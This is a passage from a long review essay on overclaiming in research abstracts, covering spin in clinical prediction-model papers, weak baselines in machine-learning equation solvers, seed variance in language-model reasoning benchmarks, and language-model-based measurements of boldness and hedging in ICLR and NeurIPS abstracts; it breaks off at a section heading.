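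Reviews differ widely in how often they find models recommended for clinical use without external validation. In the 62 cancer studies, six teams (10%) that had only developed a model named clinical use as the next step in the main text. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, found such recommendations in 74 of 133 main texts (56%). The rates probably differ partly because reviewers vary in how definite a remark must be to count as a recommendation. The abstracts in the 2023 review were less ambiguous. Twenty-one recommended a model for daily practice, and 20 of those reported on models with no external validation.

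The 56% for selective conclusions is harder to interpret. If a trial's primary outcome failed, an abstract that emphasizes the significant results obscures that failure. But when a study has no primary outcome, the same emphasis could either obscure a failure or fairly summarize a study in which most things worked, and Yuan and Tan's figure doesn't separate the two cases.

The 48% figure is weaker still, because their examples of qualifiers are "very", which strengthens a claim, and "might", which normally weakens one. Some hedges may be worth counting, since "might help doctors choose a treatment" still suggests a benefit that nobody has tested. But a single total for both kinds of word can't show whether authors were overstating their findings or being careful.

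Dhiman and colleagues handled wording better. They searched for words such as "novel" and "excellent", read each in context, and counted it only if the study's methods and results did not justify it. They found at least one such word in 35 studies (56%) and in 17 abstracts. The flagged words differ a lot in how they could affect a reader. "Novel" in the title of a paper about lymph nodes probably doesn't change how anyone is treated, but one abstract's "superior to conventional statistical methods" is a claim about evidence that might lead a hospital to choose the software. Neither team tested whether the words they counted changed how readers judged a model.

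### How well the coders agreed

None of the rates above was published with a measure of how often two coders agreed. In the audit of 423 studies, one reviewer collected the data and a second repeated the work only where there was uncertainty, so any mistakes the first reviewer made with confidence would have gone unchecked. Dhiman and colleagues had two people extract all the data, which is safer, but they published no agreement statistic either. Andaur Navarro and colleagues accept that judging spin with their framework will remain partly subjective, and recommend that anyone using it for a systematic audit consider measuring agreement.

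A simple percentage of agreement would not be enough. Leading words appeared in 9% of titles, and two coders who each flagged 9% of titles at random would agree on about 84% of them, mostly because both would leave the same titles unflagged. A useful statistic has to subtract this chance agreement.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on wording

Two teams avoided the problem by analysing numbers. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) used software to extract 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts in PubMed, a large medical database. Some researchers call an AUC above 0.7 acceptable, above 0.8 excellent and above 0.9 outstanding. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so honestly reported results should not cluster around them. The team found too many values just above each cut-off and too few just below.

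The most likely explanation is that researchers reanalyse their data until a model passes, or report the best of several. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, so it can't come only from editors rejecting weak models. The method can't identify which papers are at fault, but it shows that selection is common enough to be detectable in the literature as a whole, which the reviewers of the 62 cancer studies could not establish from methods sections.

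In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 medical imaging conference and found that more than 80% claimed to outperform existing methods. In the classification papers, where a model sorts images into categories, the median lead was one percentage point of accuracy and the median test set had 500 images, so the typical lead was about five more images classified correctly. Only 13% of these papers included a significance test.

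The team then estimated, for each paper, the probability that the new method was no better than the runner-up. It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers. A paper with a 6% chance of being wrong counts towards that total, so 86% is not the share of claims that were false. More worryingly, the probability exceeded 30% in 58% of the papers. The team had to assume how often two models get the same images right, which papers rarely report, but the conclusion held when they varied this assumption. Their simulations indicated that establishing a one-point lead would require a test set at least eight times larger than the usual 500 images.

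### Whether reporting guidelines have helped

TRIPOD, published in 2015, is the main reporting guideline for prediction models. Collins and colleagues published an update, TRIPOD+AI, in April 2024 to cover machine learning. TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items and a separate list of 13 for abstracts. Authors should say where readers can find the protocol or say that there isn't one. The abstract should give the number of patients and outcome events, the model's performance with confidence intervals, and a registration number.

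There is little sign so far that the TRIPOD+AI update has improved reporting in abstracts. Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, compared 214 abstracts on AI in orthopaedics from the 18 months before the update with 308 from the 18 months after it. The share with confidence intervals went from 18.7% to 16.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. One abstract gave a registration number before the update and three did afterwards. Singh was the only rater, though these items are much easier to score than spin. Many of the later papers must have been under way before the guideline came out, so the comparison rules out only a quick improvement.

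Other evidence is less direct. Five of the 62 cancer studies from 2019 (8%) mentioned a reporting guideline, compared with eight studies (18%) in a December 2022 sample described in *Open science practices need substantial improvement*. The second count is small, and a study can mention a guideline without following it. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, found that machine-learning papers met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items, but nearly all of those papers date from 2020 and 2021, before TRIPOD+AI existed.

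The most favourable result comes from *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies*, a review of cancer research in which every paper stated its objectives, described its data and discussed its limitations. Most competent papers would do this without a checklist. Reporting is less complete on the more demanding items. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 reported discrimination, 38 reported calibration and three tested the model on patients as they arrived.

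As with the checklist for trial abstracts, an abstract could satisfy all 13 items and still have a spun conclusion. None of the items explicitly covers how many models the team tried.

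## Machine-learning claims that rest on weak comparisons

An abstract can match its paper exactly and still mislead if the experiments were unfair. In the invented example, the research group tried forty settings for its own method and left the baseline on its defaults. If the abstract had claimed only a one-point average lead, the claim would have matched the results table, but the group would still have got that number from an unfair comparison.

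Auditors have compared abstracts with results in medical papers and at machine-learning conferences, which exposes claims that exceed a paper's evidence. This check can't catch a claim that the results support when the results themselves are misleading. Catching that requires someone to know the rival methods well or run the experiment again.

### Speed claims in fluid simulation

Engineers predict how air flows over a wing by solving partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity such as velocity changes in space to how it changes in time. Standard solvers divide the space into a grid and advance the flow in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers now also train neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster.

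McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed how fairly papers that use neural networks to solve equations compare them with standard solvers. They considered a comparison fair only if it was made at equal accuracy or equal running time and the standard solver was efficient for that equation.

The accuracy rule matters because a standard solver can always run faster on a coarser grid. For a two-dimensional flow, halving the number of points along each side leaves a quarter as many points and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the run takes about an eighth of the time. Three halvings make the solver roughly 500 times faster. If researchers compare a network that is only as accurate as the coarse grid with a solver on the fine grid, they credit the network with a speedup the solver could get just by using the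 coarse grid. McGreivy and Hakim point out that the same kind of comparison could make a method look orders of magnitude faster than itself.

The efficiency rule is harder to apply because standard methods can differ in speed by orders of magnitude, and even specialists struggle to predict which will be fastest on a given problem.

McGreivy and Hakim searched the publication lists of researchers they knew in the field, followed citations of two key papers, and added the co-authors of every article that qualified. The search found 258 authors and 358 candidate articles, 82 of which compared a learned solver's speed with a standard one's on a fluid-related equation. They judged one main comparison per article, using a numerical comparison from the abstract if the abstract gave one.

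Of the 82 articles, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. Sixty of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 made a fair comparison and two were doubtful. According to the review's ratings of each article, 35 of the 60 broke only the accuracy rule, while the other 25 used an inefficient solver, and some of those broke both rules.

An attentive reader can sometimes spot unequal accuracy in a paper's own tables. One paper compared a network's 2-second prediction with a 137-second simulation, which it had also used as the correct answer when measuring the network's error. An inefficient solver is much harder to notice without outside knowledge. But three articles compared their network with a stronger solver in the body and a weaker one in the abstract, so a reader could have found the weak comparison by checking the abstract against the body.

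The 79% depends on two reviewers' judgement of what counts as efficient, but they passed articles when unsure and emailed every article's authors. They received fifteen replies covering 23 articles. Six of the replies disagreed, and the reviewers changed six ratings. The size of the claims also fits their conclusion. The largest headline speed-up among the 14 fair comparisons is four to five times, whereas some of the weak ones led to claims of 10,000 times or more.

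### What happened when they ran the comparisons again

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten comparisons with stronger standard solvers. Six of them show the range of outcomes.

| Learned method and problem | Original speed claim | Against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | up to 1,000× faster | 7× faster |
| DeepONet, a substance carried by a flow | 24× faster | 10× slower |
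| Learned correction to a coarse solver, two-dimensional flow | 40–80× faster | slightly slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | up to 1,000× faster | 10× slower |
| Learned iterative solver, Poisson's equation | 2–3× faster | 1,000× slower |
| Neural network solver, Poisson's equation | up to 12× faster | 35–500× slower |

The standard solver won seven of the ten comparisons. These came mostly from highly cited papers with simple geometries, where standard methods perform best, so standard solvers may well win less often across the field.

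The Fourier neural operator was the most cited method in the review. Its developers timed it at 0.005 seconds, against 2.2 seconds for a standard solver on a 256-by-256 grid. That made it 440 times faster, and their headline claim was "up to three orders of magnitude faster". But the solver was also more accurate than the network. McGreivy and Hakim matched the network's accuracy with another efficient method on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, where each cell held a more detailed description of the flow than a single number. The network was only 7 times faster than this method. Even that somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because the network ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor.

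The advantage claimed for the learned correction in the third row disappeared for a different reason. Its developers correctly compared at equal accuracy, but they used a slow type of solver. Another standard type ran more than 80 times faster on the same kind of hardware, which eliminated the whole advantage. The developers reached the same conclusion when they tested a stronger solver themselves.

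None of these figures includes the time spent generating data and training the network. If that preparation takes C seconds, the standard solver takes t seconds per problem and the network is s times faster, the network saves time overall only after N = C / (t(1 − 1/s)) problems. With ten hours of preparation, a one-second solver and a sevenfold speed-up, N is 42,000. An engineer who tests designs all year might reach that number, but someone with a few hundred problems would lose time. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) re-tested one case and found a break-even point of about 16 million problems when counting only the network's own calculation, and none when counting the whole process.

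### The same test in another field

McGreivy and Hakim covered only fluids. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, applied similar rules to software that computes where to place material to make a structure stiff. They re-ran one network that generates designs, changing one condition at a time.

| Comparison | Network's speed-up |
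|---|---|
| Published timings | 134× |
| Both original programs on one machine | 78.6× |
| Efficient version of the same standard algorithm | 18.6× |
| Standard algorithm stopped once its design is as good | 3.5× |

The last figure is the best case for the standard algorithm, because Yang and Wang identified the stopping point after the runs. Replacing slow code with fast code for the same algorithm had already cut the speed-up from 78.6 to 18.6 times.

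A second method became slower than the standard one on all six test problems. Of six other methods, two kept their advantage, one kept a smaller advantage, one did worse than the standard method, and two could not be compared. One of the two that kept their advantage was still about 16,000 times faster than the algorithm it was originally compared with, so a huge speedup doesn't prove that a test was unfair. But Yang and Wang didn't look for a better standard algorithm in that case, and the original one was slow, needing more than 4,600 simulations per design.

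Yang and Wang also used language models to check 28 published speed claims. The models flagged eight as lacking evidence of equal design quality, while Yang and Wang's own review found 11. Both shares are well below the 79% for fluids, but the criteria differ and the sample is small.

### Missing negative results

Weak baselines make losing methods look like winners, but losses can also go unreported. McGreivy and Hakim took 400 articles that cited one prominent paper and kept the 232 whose abstracts mentioned good or bad experimental results. Of those abstracts, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad results.

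The reviewers also sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which learn a solution by training on the equation itself. These networks are usually far slower than standard solvers, and the authors must have known this because they had run a standard solver to check the networks' accuracy. Only seven of the 60 articles gave the relative speed anywhere, and five of those gave it in the abstract.

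McGreivy and Hakim contrast that 8% of abstracts with 80% among the 76 articles claiming a win. The contrast is partly built in, because those 76 had to compare speed somewhere to be included and the other 60 did not. Seven in 60 is still low. Specialists would know that these networks are slow, but a newcomer, or a program summarizing the paper, would probably find no sign of it.

### Reasoning gains that one lucky run can produce

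Comparisons in fluid simulation were usually weak because of the competing method, but in tests of language models they are often weak because of chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested methods for improving small models at mathematics. One common test, AIME 2024, has 30 competition questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

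They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which words the model draws. Scores on the small tests often varied by more than ten points. In their later standardized test, one model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If scores follow a bell curve, two identical models with that spread, each tested once, would differ by two or more questions almost half the time. A researcher could easily report such a gap as progress. The original developers had averaged between one and 64 runs.

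Other choices mattered too:

- Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Changing top-p, a setting that limits the draw to the likeliest words, moved them by up to 8.
- Running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8.
- Switching evaluation software lowered one model from 22.2% to 17.7% and left another at 26.6%.

Differences of this size can reorder a ranking in which most models score around 30%. Prompt format is especially risky because it affects models unequally. Models trained to follow instructions did worse without the chat format they had learned, while some untuned models may do better without it. A researcher who uses one format for both can unintentionally lower the baseline's score.

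Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested every method on the same hardware and software, using the best settings for each and ten seeds on the small tests. The tests included AIME 2025, a newer set of questions.

| Model | Added training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | None (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 |
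| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None (starting point) | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 | 26.0 |

Open-RS, DeepScaleR and FastCuRL were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The gains of 10 to 15% that Open-RS's developers had reported on several tests disappeared when the model was retested. DeepScaleR kept its gain. Its 8.3-point lead on the 2024 questions is about three times the uncertainty left after ten runs, and it gained almost as much on the 2025 questions. FastCuRL's gain shrank on the 2025 questions, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its training had fitted the 2024 questions too closely. OpenThinker and most of the other models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, kept their gains on both sets of questions.

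The abstract of this re-test is itself too broad. It describes reinforcement learning as yielding "only modest improvements", which fits most of the models built on R1-Distill. But reinforcement learning raised another small model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, from 51.7% to 73.5% on a 500-question test, and the body of the paper calls such gains substantial. The developer's own instruction-tuned version did about as well, at 74.7%, so reinforcement learning may not have been the best choice, but it still improved the model a great deal.

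### An old complaint, now with measurements

Researchers described these problems well before anyone counted how often they occurred. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) listed four faults: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language, as in loose claims of "human-level" performance.

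The fault closest to using a weak baseline is failing to identify the cause of an improvement. In one example, researchers had credited a series of gains in language modelling to new network designs. When another team tuned all the designs equally well, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. A 2009 study of search engines found that a long series of improvements over the same weak baselines had added up to little. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2019) quotes a complaint about a research culture that "emphasizes wins".

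Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples by hand, partly from their own papers, and only speculated that the faults were becoming more common. Later researchers have measured how often such faults occur and re-run experiments, at least in a few subfields. More detailed standards also exist, such as *REFORMS* (2023), a checklist of 32 questions that 19 researchers agreed on for science that uses machine learning. Brandstetter, one of whose papers McGreivy and Hakim had rated unfair, acknowledged in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024) that fair comparison is difficult and called for harder test problems.

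Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, used a language model to compare 8,485 abstracts submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with alternative versions written from the same methods and results. They found that the strength of the claims rose sharply after 2023, and that the abstracts with the strongest claims also showed the most signs of AI-assisted writing. The method takes each paper's results as given, so it can't detect a weak baseline.

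### What an early method's abstract should claim

A new method may deserve publication even if it performs worse than one that specialists have refined for decades. Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously the related objection that high standards could hold back unusual ideas. They mention a breakthrough image-recognition paper that combined several techniques without testing each separately. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but the result was so important that it might not have been worth waiting for those tests. McGreivy and Hakim think a paper should be rejected for an unfair comparison, but not for failing to beat a baseline.

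This is a good argument for publishing early work, but it doesn't justify claiming to have beaten the standard methods. Authors whose contribution is a new idea can say so in the abstract and add that existing solvers are still faster. If they claim a speed-up, they should state which method they compared theirs against, at what accuracy, on what hardware, and whether they counted training. For the Fourier neural operator, a fair version would be: "At equal accuracy on a two-dimensional flow problem, our network on a graphics processor is 7 times faster than an efficient standard solver on a laptop, excluding training."

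Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, show that an abstract can carry this much detail. They compared networks with well-chosen standard solvers on three problems. They state in the abstract that they excluded training costs, that networks do best at low to moderate accuracy, and that standard solvers do better when users need high accuracy. An engineer screening thousands of rough designs can tell from this that a network may help, and that the final design should be checked with a standard solver.

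For a reasoning method, the equivalent sentence gives the average gain over the starting model, the number of runs, the spread between runs, and a result on questions newer than the training data. DeepScaleR's would read: "Over ten runs, our training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points between runs."

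## How far ICLR and NeurIPS abstracts exceed their evidence

Nobody could re-run the experiments in the thousands of papers submitted each year to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. So researchers who measure overclaiming on that scale usually assume each paper's results are correct and check whether the wording goes beyond them.

NeurIPS asks authors, in the first question of its checklist, whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes the checklist with one paper's answers. According to the guidelines, reviewers will not look kindly on a "no". This gives authors a strong reason to answer "yes", so their answers are poor evidence of how common overclaiming is.

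### Scoring claims against the rest of the paper

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that scores each claim for overstatement from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They collected 872 papers, 659 from ICLR and 213 from NeurIPS. To limit the effect of reviewer disagreement, they kept only papers to which every reviewer had given the same overall score.

Eight language models read each sentence of the papers' abstracts and introductions and voted on whether it stated one of the paper's own contributions or only gave background. This produced 10,641 claims. To find evidence for each claim, the models received numbered sentences from the rest of the paper and returned the numbers of those that supported it, which made it harder for them to invent evidence. The five models that could also read images judged whether each table or figure was relevant. In hand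 checks of small samples, the models were right about more than 98% of the sentences and 91% of the evidence.

A search for supporting evidence can miss the sentence that undermines a claim. In the invented example, the appendix's mention of forty settings supports nothing in the abstract, so the models could easily leave it out and score the claim on the favourable evidence alone.

Each model scored each claim using the paper's evidence, then rescored it once for each peer review, with that review added. Reviewers know things that a paper may not mention, such as a stronger baseline it should have used. Adding reviews raised the average score by only 0.028, but 73% of scores below 0.3 rose and 79% of those above 0.7 fell. James and colleagues take this as a sign that reviews calibrate the models. It could also be partly noise, since an unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by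 a more ordinary one whenever anyone rates the same thing twice.

The team next trained smaller models to reproduce the panel's scores. To demonstrate the best one, they took a claim from a 2023 paper that one of them had co-written and reworded it by hand, keeping the evidence the same. The paper is about embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. It reported that a certain kind of training moves embeddings, pictured as points in space, towards the origin, where every number is zero.

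| Score | Wording of the claim | The model's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Observations "suggest" that this movement is "one of several dynamics" organizing the space | None |
| 0.2 | The space "is directed towards the origin during training", with more areas "better defined" | Leaves out the conditions under which this happens |
| 0.6 | A "consistent inward movement" that "clarifies under-represented regions" | The evidence shows a trend, and nothing directly about those regions |
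| 0.85 | "We formally prove" that embeddings "converge at the origin" | The evidence is measurements and plots, with no proof |

The order is sensible, but the boldest version is easy to judge because a paper either contains a proof or doesn't. A harder and more typical test would be a claim about "language models" that rests on one small model. The 0.1 version is also the vaguest of the four. The system penalizes only claims that go too far, so an author could get a low score by claiming very little.

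To check the panel's scores, two people with PhD-level training each rated 30 claims from 1 to 5. Agreement between the people and the models was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for such a subjective judgement. But 30 claims are less than 0.3% of the total, and it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from the models without knowing how well the two people agreed with each other. The small model used for the rewordings adds its own error. Its scores typically differed from the panel's average by about 0.15, so the gap between the first two rows of the table is too small to mean much.

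James and colleagues do not estimate how common overstatement is. They plot the distribution of scores but set no cut-off above which a claim counts as overstated. Even with a cut-off, the result would apply only to papers whose reviewers all agreed, and it would cover introductions as well as abstracts. The system is better suited to pointing reviewers to doubtful sentences, and its developers recommend using a high score as a prompt for closer reading, not as grounds for rejection.

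### Thirty versions of the same abstract

Bold wording can be fair if the results are strong, so Qiu and colleagues tried to account for the strength of the results in their study of 8,485 ICLR abstracts. For each paper, a language model extracted the methods, experiments and results. A model then used this material to write 30 new abstracts, each within 15 words of the original's length and in the style of a different persona. The personas included a sleep-deprived PhD student, an overly cautious statistician and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. GPT-4o compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and picked the one with the stronger and more sensationalized claims.

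The team turned these wins and losses into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each abstract a positive strength π, and the probability that abstract A beats abstract B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The score is the natural logarithm of π. The PhD student persona scored 0.98, so its π is about 2.65, and the cautious statistician scored −1.84, so its π is about 0.16. A real abstract with a score of 0 has a π of 1. GPT-4o should therefore judge that abstract bolder than the PhD student's version 1/(1 + 2.65) = 27% of the time, and bolder than the statistician's version 1/(1 + 0.16) = 86% of the time. In practice, the team starts with an abstract's 30 results and finds the score that best fits them. An abstract that won every comparison would get an infinite score, so the team added a correction that pulls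 scores towards the middle.

The scores don't depend much on which personas the team chose. When they repeatedly split the personas into two random sets of 15, the two sets produced similar rankings of the papers, with an average correlation of 0.89. They also recruited 42 people with computer science degrees to judge 69 pairs of abstracts. The majority agreed with GPT-4o on 61 pairs (88.4%), but only 24 of the 69 pairs included a real abstract.

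This is good evidence that GPT-4o recognizes bold writing much as people do. It is much weaker evidence about whether the bold abstracts exceed their evidence, because GPT-4o and the human judges saw only the two abstracts, not the results. A score of 0 also marks a position among the personas, not the point where claims match the results. About two-thirds of the personas wrote more boldly than the original human-written abstracts, despite instructions not to be too promotional, so an abstract could be more cautious than most of the personas and still overclaim.

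For comparison, Qiu and colleagues also gave a model each abstract with the paper's methods and results and asked it to rate overclaiming directly, from 1 (none) to 10 (extreme). The ratings clustered around 2 and 3. If they are accurate, mild overclaiming is normal at ICLR and extreme overclaiming is rare. But the human check covered only the pairwise comparisons, and a model that gives nearly every abstract a 2 or a 3 may just be bad at telling them apart.

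### Bold abstracts and attention

A one-point increase in the boldness score was associated with about 25 more citations, three more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and two or three more tweets. These figures allow for a paper's average review score, subfield and year. An extra point from the reviewers was associated with about 89 more citations. Boldness had almost no correlation with review scores (−0.015). Qiu and colleagues explain that reviewers read the whole paper, while most other people see little beyond the abstract.

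That explanation is plausible, but the data can't establish that visionary framing causes the attention. Reviewers often disagree, so their average score is only a rough measure of quality. A group that knows it has an important result may write boldly and be cited for the result. The analysis also didn't adjust for how well known the authors were, and a famous laboratory might write more boldly and be cited more regardless of how it writes.

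In the direct ratings of overclaiming, by contrast, each extra point was associated with 26 fewer citations, although this estimate is imprecise (standard error 13). If both findings hold, readers may reward an ambitious vision but not claims that go beyond a paper's results. The boldness finding is therefore better evidence of an incentive to sound visionary than of an incentive to overclaim.

### How much of the change comes from AI-assisted writing

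Boldness declined slightly from 2018 to 2022, then rose after 2023. To find out whether AI writing tools were responsible for the rise, Qiu and colleagues sorted 2,000 abstracts from 2024 and 2025 into ten equal groups by boldness. They used the frequency of words that language models use more than people do to estimate how much of each group was AI-written. The estimate was 9.0% in the most cautious group and 20.9% in the boldest.

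A detector that misclassified bold writing as AI writing could produce the same pattern. The team tested this on abstracts from 2017 to 2023, and the detector's estimate of AI writing stayed below 1% at every level of boldness. So the link between boldness and AI-assisted writing is probably real.

Their abstract goes further and describes the rise as "largely driven" by AI writing tools. The published figures allow a rough check. Averaged across the ten groups, boldness rose by 0.41, from −0.97 in 2017 to 2023 to −0.56 in 2024 and 2025. If AI-written and other abstracts within each group are about equally bold, the AI-written ones in the later period average −0.15 and the others −0.63. Removing the AI-written ones would then lower the later mean by only 0.07, less than a fifth of the rise.

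On these numbers, most of the increase came from abstracts that show no clear sign of AI writing, so "largely driven" is itself an overclaim. The tools' real contribution could be larger than measured, because the detector may miss abstracts that a chatbot only polished, and authors may pick up the style from other people's abstracts.

Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, looked for the same link in a collection of 17 million papers from all fields. They counted 139 promotional words and found that computer science had overtaken business as the field that uses them most. In computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, the quarter of recent abstracts with the most AI-favoured vocabulary had about 30% more promotional words than the quarter with the least. Some of that difference probably comes from counting the same words in both measures,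 because "groundbreaking" is one of the ten strongest signs of AI writing on their list and lists of promotional words usually include it.

### Counting hedges

Word counts are easy to make and repeat. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) counted how often ten hedges, including "may", "could" and "suggest", appear in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and two other conferences. It compared papers submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with later ones.

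| Per 1,000 words | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 1.88 | 1.45 | −22.8% |
| Assertive words, such as "show" and "outperform" | 9.29 | 9.25 | −0.4% |

Hedges declined by 31.1% within NeurIPS and 20.7% within ICLR, so the overall fall isn't explained by two of the conferences appearing only in the later period. The absolute change is small because hedges were already rare. At the average abstract length of 177 words, it is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. In a random pairing of an older abstract with a newer one, the older one would have the higher rate of hedging about 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

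Jang and colleagues argue that a fall in hedges without a rise in assertive words suggests that AI tools are removing caution, because a change in research norms would have increased assertive words too. But authors can become less cautious without using the seven verbs on the assertive list more often. The study also compares only two periods, and the team didn't identify which abstracts AI had helped to write. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that hedging fell in preprints on AI, statistics and quantitative biology but rose on medRxiv, a site for medical preprints, so if AI tools are removing hedges, they aren't doing so in every field.

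The flat count of assertive words is also only weak evidence against a rise in overstated wording. Words such as "show" and "demonstrate" signal that evidence follows, and James and colleagues found them slightly less often in claims with high overstatement scores. Those claims contained more words like "fully", "completely" and "guaranteed", which are not on the assertive list.

### Why fewer hedges need not mean more spin

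A hedge can be part of the spin, as in the claim that an untested model "might help doctors choose a treatment". Deleting that claim removes a hedge and makes the abstract more honest. Other hedges have nothing to do with the paper's results. "Language models may give false answers" usually introduces the problem the authors want to solve, so replacing "may" with "often" doesn't exaggerate what they achieved.

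Authors also need fewer hedges if they have better evidence. The average paper in the *SciZoom* collection grew from 9,441 words to 13,940, not counting its abstract, references or appendices. Some of that extra text may describe more experiments, though longer papers are not necessarily better tested. To find out whether spin had increased, someone would have to compare a sample of abstracts with the papers' results and look for missing hedges.

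Most overclaims about scope don't depend on hedges at all. The invented abstract's "improves reasoning in language models" contains no word from either list.

### Counting promotional words

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that the rate of sensational words in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024, or from about two to about three per abstract. Words about novelty more than doubled and words about scale tripled. The rate rose more slowly in preprints outside machine learning, and the gap widened faster after 2022.

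How much of this is exaggeration depends on which words increased. For *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025), three researchers read sentences from the abstracts of successful US medical grant applications and judged whether each use of a word was promotional. They judged "groundbreaking" to be hype every time, "innovative" 82% of the time, "novel" 36% and "first" 34%. A word count treats all four words alike. The proportions may differ in machine learning, where "robust", also on the usual lists of hype words, is often a technical term for a model that keeps working when its inputs change.

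Words about scale are just as ambiguous. In the *SciZoom* collection, the phrase "extensive experiments across" appeared in 17 of 16,754 abstracts before ChatGPT's release and in 273 of 28,192 afterwards. The phrase is probably accurate in some of these abstracts and just a stock phrase in others.

### Language models judging AI-assisted writing

Word counts have the advantage of working the same way on abstracts from 2015 and 2025, while a language model acting as a judge may not. Rangarajan and Krishnan asked six models to rate how readable NeurIPS abstracts were. The ratings stayed roughly level until 2022 and then rose sharply. Fifteen standard readability formulas, based mostly on word and sentence length, indicated that the abstracts had become harder to read. The formulas are crude and may be wrong, but the models' ratings jumped just as AI writing tools spread, as would happen if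 models give higher ratings to the kind of prose they produce.

The same preference could distort measurements of overclaiming in either direction. If GPT-4o gives higher boldness scores to abstracts with phrases typical of AI writing, part of the rise after 2023 comes from its scoring rather than from bolder claims. But the panel that scored claims against their papers may have missed overstatement in recent papers if fluent AI prose makes weak claims seem better supported.

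Qiu and colleagues partly address the first worry. A model wrote all the persona abstracts, and those with more AI-favoured vocabulary did not score as bolder (the correlation was 0.04). That makes a large distortion less likely, but the test didn't use real abstracts. A better check would be to have people and GPT-4o compare real abstracts from before and after 2023, and see whether they agree equally well for both periods.

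### Testing a claim without judging its wording

For one common type of claim, nobody has to judge the wording. Authors call a method "state of the art" when they believe it outperforms all existing ones, and Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of abstracts using the phrase often exceeds 30% at major AI conferences. Authors usually base the claim on the highest average score across several tasks. Oh proposes three further checks on a lead of that kind, all of which use the scores already in the results table:

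- **Size:** the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks should be more than 0.2.
- **Consistency:** the method should win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Stability:** the method should still be ahead after the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

In the invented example, the new method's leads on the five benchmarks were 6, 1, 0, −1 and −1 points. The average lead is 1 point and the standard deviation is 2.9, a ratio of 0.34, so the method passes the size check. It fails on consistency because it won only two of the five benchmarks. It also fails on stability because removing arithmetic, where it led by 6, puts the baseline ahead by an average of a quarter of a point.

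Oh applied these checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. The model with the better average failed at least one check in more than half of the pairs. Because the pairs came from leaderboards and not from abstracts, this result doesn't measure how many "state of the art" claims are unjustified. The checks also can't detect a weak baseline. But they don't require a language model as a judge, and authors can run them in a few minutes before submitting. Authors whose method leads on average but loses on most tasks could then write "highest average score" instead of "state of the art".

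## Abstracts that generalize from one model to all AI

The invented abstract refers to "language models", although the research group tested only one. Researchers who evaluate existing chatbots often generalize in the same way. They give one model a set of medical or legal questions and then conclude that "AI" can or cannot do the job. Companies replace their models every few months, so such a conclusion may be out of date as well as too broad. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured both problems across thousands of papers.

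### From 112,303 records to 18,574 evaluations

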